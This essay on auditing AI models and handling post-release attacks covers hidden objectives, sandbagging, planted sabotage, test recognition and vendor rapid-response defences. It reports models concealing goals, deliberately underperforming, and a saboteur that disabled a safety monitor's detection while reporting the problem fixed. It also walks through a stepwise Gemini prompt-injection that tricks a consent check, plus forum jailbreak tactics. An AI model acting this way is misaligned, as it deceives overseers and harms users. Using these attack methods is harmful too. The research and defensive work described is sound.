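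### A hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and tested whether four teams of researchers could find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed despite extensive efforts.

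The objective was to get high scores by exploiting mistakes in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages.

1. Train it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.
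2. Train it to prefer answers that exploit these errors, leaving five of the errors out.
3. Have an automated red team try to make it confess, and train it to prefer answers that give nothing away.

After stage 2, the model also exploited the five errors it had never practised on, which suggests that it had learned the general objective rather than a list of habits. Before stage 3, the red team could get it to explain what it was doing. After stage 3, it almost never confessed, even when the red team already knew the secret, but it exploited the errors as often as before. The researchers intended this concealment, but a developer who penalised every confession a red team obtained, hoping to correct the model, might produce it by accident.

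The results are only weak evidence that access to the weights and data explains why three of the four teams succeeded, because only one team lacked that access. If access had no effect and three teams still succeeded, there would be a one in four chance that the team without access was the one that failed.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds better evidence, because AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so these rates may overstate how well they would do on others. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were essential. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours,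 although a person had to review many transcripts to spot them. With only ten flaws, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

### Audits with clean models

An auditor who flags every model will never miss a flaw, so a fair test includes models without planted flaws. Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

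A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to classify the five models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. They classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging. In another 80 hours they could also train the models, and they then got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

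Training on a single correct answer to a test question did, however, restore both sandbaggers to full performance. The sandbaggers misbehaved on every relevant test question that lacked the password, so training on those questions could correct the flaw. Training failed in *Sleeper Agents* because the model misbehaved only on inputs that the trainer didn't have. Similarly, training the sandbaggers on tasks where they were not underperforming had little effect. The innocent models also sometimes improved after one correct answer, so the testers could remove sandbagging more reliably than they could detect it.

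Auditors did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts using some 700 starting instructions. A researcher with two hours to examine the results classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do one time in 32. In one transcript, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported the problem fixed.

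The three saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so this was an easy case. Even so, the automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of them. The agent had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged scores over thousands of conversations. A red-team report that gives only an average can hide a flaw that the red team has already found.

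*AuditBench* covers far more models. It has 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which makes 56 models. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

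| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many text openings for the model to continue, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose first words the agent chooses | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

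The three best tools used many prompts written by a second model, and they gave no improvement when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. The Petri summaries made the investigator better at finding some behaviours and worse at finding others. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, up from 17 without them, it noticed that models deferred to mistaken users. But it noticed an excessive concern for animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it spent its time following up Petri's suggestions.

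The way the researchers planted the flaw affected success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training, and no tool helped much with those. Nobody knows which group is more like a commercial model with a natural flaw, so a tool that detects flaws very well in one group could be nearly useless in practice.

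### Reaching the trigger

Red-teaming and adversarial training both search for inputs that make a system fail. A hidden disposition is a tendency to misbehave under some condition, and attacks reveal it only if one of them meets that condition, which may not look like an attack. A red team might send the email assistant thousands of forged system messages and never think to send a harmless email containing the reference number that triggers the misbehavior.

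For example, some models in *AuditBench* give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. An investigator limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the investigator had a model write the user's messages, the model kept inventing users who said they were from Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

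Other methods look for traces that planting the flaw left in the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's output probabilities before and after the training that planted the flaw. On the model with the hidden objective, the words whose probabilities changed most included "chocolate" and the names of programming languages in the planted errors. The method requires a copy of the earlier model, which the developer has but an outside tester may not.

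*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) came close to finding the trigger of an open sleeper agent. Its top-ranked phrases were all about deployment, but none produced the planted answer. A red team that scored only outputs would have recorded those phrases as failed attacks.

The results of such methods also depend on how the flaw got into the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and colleagues in which findings about models' internals changed strongly and unpredictably with the procedure used to plant the flaw.

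### Models that recognise tests

A trigger can also be a situation. If a model misbehaves only when a conversation doesn't look like a test, testers can't easily trigger the misbehaviour. One of the Anthropic saboteurs reasoned along these lines when an employee without authority told it to release another AI model. It considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing would earn trust it could use for sabotage later. It refused, and anyone who scored only its actions would have marked this as good behaviour.

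The effect on a clean result is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a flawed model fails with probability p when it takes a conversation for real, and never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the failure rate that testers measure is

(1 − r) × p

and n tests without a failure carry only as much information about p as n(1 − r) tests would on a model that recognised none. With 1,000 clean tests and r = 0, the rule of three puts the upper bound on p at 0.3%. With r = 0.9 the bound is 3%, and with r = 1 the tests reveal nothing about p, however many there are.

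Nobody has measured r directly, but several 2026 studies and system cards give indirect evidence. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but that assumes the models answered honestly.

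It is harder to establish how often models notice a test without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. A model's text can be a poor guide to its activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that activations suggested the model recognised a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Of single turns, 6.5% showed signs of recognition in the activations alone, 0.8% in the text alone and 0.3% in both, while 9.4% were unclear. Reading only the text would have missed about 85% of the turns that showed signs of recognition.

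For the same reason, a fall in written mentions of tests may not be good news. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found fewer such mentions in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of tests, or that its awareness might be less visible.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering activations related to test recognition, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues ran a similar experiment on open reasoning models and found small effects at most.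 In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

Evaluators have nevertheless discarded results because of test recognition. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised their three extreme scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo cited strong test recognition as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. OpenAI tells readers of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to interpret an absence of observed failures alongside the findings on test recognition.

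Clean results are more doubtful for flaws that could depend on whether the mailbox is real. By contrast, if the email assistant forwards invoices because it can't tell a stranger's instruction from its user's, it will probably do so in a test mailbox too. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. The assistant's developer could get one by mixing test mailboxes with real ones, used with their owners' permission, and asking the model to tell them apart.

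## What turned up after release

After release, people attack the system in real mailboxes, so testers no longer have to make an artificial setting convincing. The system is also connected to phones, browsers and other products that the test environment may have left out, and attackers can keep trying for years.

However, the developer learns only about attacks that somebody noticed:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share of successes noticed and reported

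Usually only the number of reports is known. Suppose ten users of the email assistant report leaked invoices in a year. If strangers made a million attempts and victims noticed every success, the attack success rate was 0.001%. If strangers made 10,000 attempts and victims noticed one success in 100, the rate was 10%. An absence of reports is even harder to interpret. If victims notice 1% of successes, 100 successful attacks have a 37% chance of producing no reports.

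Covert tests of released products avoid part of this problem, because the testers know how often they tried. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four such tests that the US Government Accountability Office ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots first refused, then gave the testers information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate a rate, but most reports of field cases don't include the number of attempts at all.

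### A way around Google's fixes for Gemini

Researchers at the security firm SafeBreach showed that a calendar invitation could carry a prompt injection to Gemini, Google's assistant. One technique they used was delayed tool invocation, which Johann Rehberger had published earlier. The attacker plants text instructing the assistant to act only when the user next says something harmless, such as "thanks". Google, which was already running adaptive attacks on Gemini, then blocked this technique.

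SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that when Or Yair, one of the firm's researchers, retried the old technique, Gemini refused it every time, so the fix worked against the attack it was meant for. By trial and error, Yair inferred that the new check compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission. He then found a way to satisfy the check without the user's knowledge.

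1. The user asks Gemini's voice assistant to read out new notifications. One is a message from the attacker.
2. The planted text makes Gemini ask for permission to do something, such as opening the user's motorised windows, in a form the user will miss. The question is in a foreign language, or in the text of a link, which the assistant displays but doesn't read aloud.
3. Gemini then asks a harmless question aloud, for example whether the user is still there.
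4. The user says yes, and the check treats this as consent to open the windows.

Yair also used the method to start a video call from the victim's phone. He could change Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task, neither of which the earlier attack had achieved. The attack's technique and route were new, and so was some of the harm it caused. It also depended on details of the finished product that a red team typing its attacks into a chat window would never have discovered, such as the voice assistant skipping link text.

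Google responded by improving a content classifier, and confirmed that this stopped the reported attacks. It is unknown whether it also stops other ways of hiding a question. Like David C, Yair blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in a single model.

The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique on real victims. SafeBreach lists no CVE, the usual public identifier for a software flaw. The OECD's international monitor of AI incidents and hazards still has an entry for the case, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026). The entry is dated the day SafeBreach published, more than six months after Google confirmed the fix. A count of attacks based on such entries would include a case with no known victim and put it in the wrong year.

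### A criminal service built on Claude

Some attackers advertise what they have done. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller who calls himself Trim. In March 2026, Trim posted six techniques on a criminal forum for getting Claude Opus to write malware. One starts with innocent professional questions so that the model takes the user for a legitimate security auditor. In another, the user blames an earlier refusal on a lost connection and continues with a milder request.

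In June, Trim returned with an automated service that scans websites for weaknesses. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue the most serious ones, a second model to write reports, and fourteen conventional scanning tools. The jailbreak techniques mostly reworded or combined familiar ones, such as false authority and gradual escalation. The harm was also not new. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes similar products built on other companies' models. The service mainly lets customers avoid learning to jailbreak a model themselves.

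There had already been some warning, since Opus 4.8 refused only 89% of malicious coding requests in Anthropic's tests. It is much less certain how well Trim's methods work. He claims that one technique succeeds 90% of the time, but he was trying to build a reputation on the forum, and nobody has published a check of that figure. The seller also claims that part of the service's prompt comes from leaked instructions for Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. The conventional tools can do a good deal of scanning by themselves, so it is hard to tell how much Claude adds.

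The date of the first post is uncertain. Maor gives 13 March, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report on the same research, gives 31 March. Neither mentions a fix. On Maor's dates, 100 days passed between the tutorial and the product. Anthropic could have used that time to turn all six techniques into training examples, if its staff were reading the forum. Closing Trim's account would have achieved less, since he had bought his access key from a reseller for $4.

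### Known attacks that still worked

Some failures after release involve attacks that the developer could have tested beforehand. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tried three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) used DeepSeek's public interface to ask for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

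| Attack | Success | Attacker's time | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | – | User's message |
| Public jailbreak that simulates a developer's test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | User's message |
| Invented user with special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User's message and system prompt |
| Forged safety check at the start of the reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes | User's message, system prompt and start of the reply |

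A developer who tested only direct requests would have reported a perfect score. The public jailbreak was the easiest of the three attacks and the most successful. Someone had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

DeepSeek had also received general warnings. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model, and every one worked (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek can still put a filter in front of its own interface, but it can't repair the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded, so the jailbreak will keep working on those copies indefinitely.

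Companies that keep their weights private can repair a model at any time, but a repair may not last. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher working with the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He told Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, he retried one, called Inception, and says exactly the same prompts still worked. He also says the company didn't reply to his reports.

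This is one researcher's account, and nobody else appears to have confirmed it. In April 2025, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described a jailbreak of that name that begins by asking the model to imagine a fictional scenario. If the researcher is right, Claude was vulnerable to it about 19 months later.

Developers could catch such cases with little effort by testing every new version against all the attacks they have recorded, and a static attack set is the right tool for this.

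Other safeguards fail without being attacked. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters for conversations about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by its contractors. Thousands of hours spent attacking those filters would not have revealed this, because finding it required checking where they were running.

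The software around a model can also have flaws that remain unfixed after release. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs that connect AI assistants to other systems through a standard Anthropic introduced. Retraining the model would not fix these flaws. Companies had fixed the five that the firm made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed.

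### A disputed jailbreak

People may also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's filters block help with cyberattacks and, as a precaution, many requests that are probably harmless. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the filters. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

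Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, thinks the model did nothing wrong. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 some insecure code. The model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and the researchers turned the result into scripts for testing the repairs. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

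Only the wording of the attack was new. Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a different indirect request for the same help. Tom's Hardware reports that government testers reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended.

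Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. This would distinguish cases that would count equally in a simple tally of jailbreaks. The Fable 5 case would score very low on the first criterion. The public DeepSeek jailbreak would score high on the other three, because it worked in every domain FAR.AI tested, needed no skill and was available online.

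### How vendors respond

Google has published a fairly detailed account of its process for Workspace, the group of products that includes Gmail and Docs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes these stages:

1. Collect attacks. They come from human and automated red teams, a bounty programme, events at which invited researchers attack unreleased features, and public reports.
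2. Catalogue them. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, record its technique and impact, and assign it to someone.
3. Write variants. A program expands each attack into many similar ones.
4. Apply quick fixes. Staff can change a rule that requires the user's confirmation, restrict which tools may follow one another, or block a text pattern, all without retraining anything.
5. Retrain. Google updates its classifiers and Gemini itself on part of the generated data, and rewrites the instructions for defences that rely on a language model.
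6. Measure. Google simulates attacks on the finished products with and without the new defence.

The last stage tests the whole product, which is a strength. However, the same generator writes both the training and the test attacks, so a defence could pass the tests and still miss a new technique like Yair's. Google would then have to wait until someone discovered that technique before starting again at stage 1.

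Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell offer a possible explanation for why this cycle continues. According to Willison's summary of their work, models judge who wrote a text partly by its style. When the researchers rewrote planted text to look less like a model's own reasoning, without changing its meaning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Each fix teaches the model to distrust certain texts, but an attacker can look for another style that it trusts. The researchers expect injection defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can reliably tell who is speaking.

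OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, promised systems to spot and block attack campaigns quickly. Within days, users were posting successful prompt injections against Atlas. In one example (Fortune, 2025), a web page hid "copy to clipboard" actions in its buttons. Willison points out that OpenAI has an advantage because it can watch for new attacks across all its users, but this doesn't help the first people a new attack reaches.

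In December OpenAI released a retrained Atlas agent with stronger safeguards around it, after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI reports that this attacker found strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming nor outside reports. This is good evidence that internal searches can find attacks before they are published, but weaker evidence that they can find them before criminals, who have no reason to publish theirs. OpenAI can also imitate attacks it observes in use and add them to the same training, and it uses records of successful attacks to improve both the model and its monitoring.

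Neither Google nor OpenAI gives response times in these accounts. Google reports a 75% increase in its generation of synthetic data, but this measures how much training material it produces, not how soon users are protected. Two of the cases above include dates. SafeBreach reported its Gemini attack on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed the fix on 14 November, 89 days later, though it may have been working earlier. Anthropic had its new Fable 5 classifier within 18 days of the export controls. Its most capable public model was offline, which gave it more reason to hurry but also meant that no users were exposed in the meantime.

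Anthropic has since opened a bounty for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. If the Inception researcher's complaint is accurate, the problem came earlier, in getting anyone to read the report.

### Blocking a class of attack from one example

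A quick response can achieve only as much as a developer can learn from a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024), using six jailbreak techniques and three models that each had a filter on incoming messages.

1. The defender sees one or more successful examples of each technique.
2. A language model makes 1,000 attempts to write new attacks in the same style but with different harmful goals. The researchers call this proliferation.
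3. The defender uses these attacks, along with harmless messages, to update the defence. In the most successful of five methods, this means retraining the filter, then adjusting its threshold so that it refuses about as much as before.
4. The researchers test the updated system on fresh attacks that use the same techniques, and on altered versions that the defender has not seen.

When one example of each technique was available, retraining the filter reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% for the same techniques and 93.6% for altered versions. Much of this reduction came from proliferation, which means generating more attack examples from the observed ones. Across both kinds of attack, an average of 12% succeeded when the filter trained only on copies of the observed examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated examples.

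In another method, a language model wrote text patterns to block. This also worked well against the original techniques, but its effectiveness dropped much more against the altered versions. The pattern blocks that Google uses as quick fixes probably have the same weakness, so they are best treated as a stopgap until retraining is finished.

The altered versions were new wordings or combinations of known techniques. One replaced a simple cipher with Morse code, and another put a gradual, multi-turn attack into code. Peng and colleagues never held out a whole technique, so their results show how well a developer can respond to a technique after seeing it once, but not how well it is prepared for a new one. They also chose the altered versions in advance, so the 93.6% probably overstates protection against adaptive attacks.

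The estimate of how few harmless messages the retrained filter refuses may be optimistic too. Retraining barely increased these refusals, but the test messages came from the same public collection as the harmless training examples. Most of the six techniques, such as writing in Morse code, also look nothing like ordinary conversation, so few innocent users would write that way. Anthropic faced a harder problem with Fable 5 because programmers often ask a model to fix code, and its new filter did raise more false alarms.

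*DARWIN* (2026) extends this idea by continually training a filter against a program that invents new jailbreak strategies, without waiting for real attackers. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter in the comparison. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, and the benchmarks are fixed lists rather than adaptive attacks.

However good the filter, a response can start only after somebody notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. If so, the damage before the fix depends on two delays:

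successful attacks before the fix = successes per day × (days until noticed + days until fixed)

Suppose an attack on the email assistant succeeds 50 times a day, nobody notices for 30 days, and the fix takes another 18. The attack succeeds 2,400 times in total. If the developer could retrain the filter in one day, it would still succeed 1,550 times, so noticing the attack sooner would help more than fixing it faster. Peng and colleagues conclude that rapid response works best when each failure does little damage. A leaked invoice may do little damage, but if one harmful answer could cause a catastrophe, the fix would come too late.
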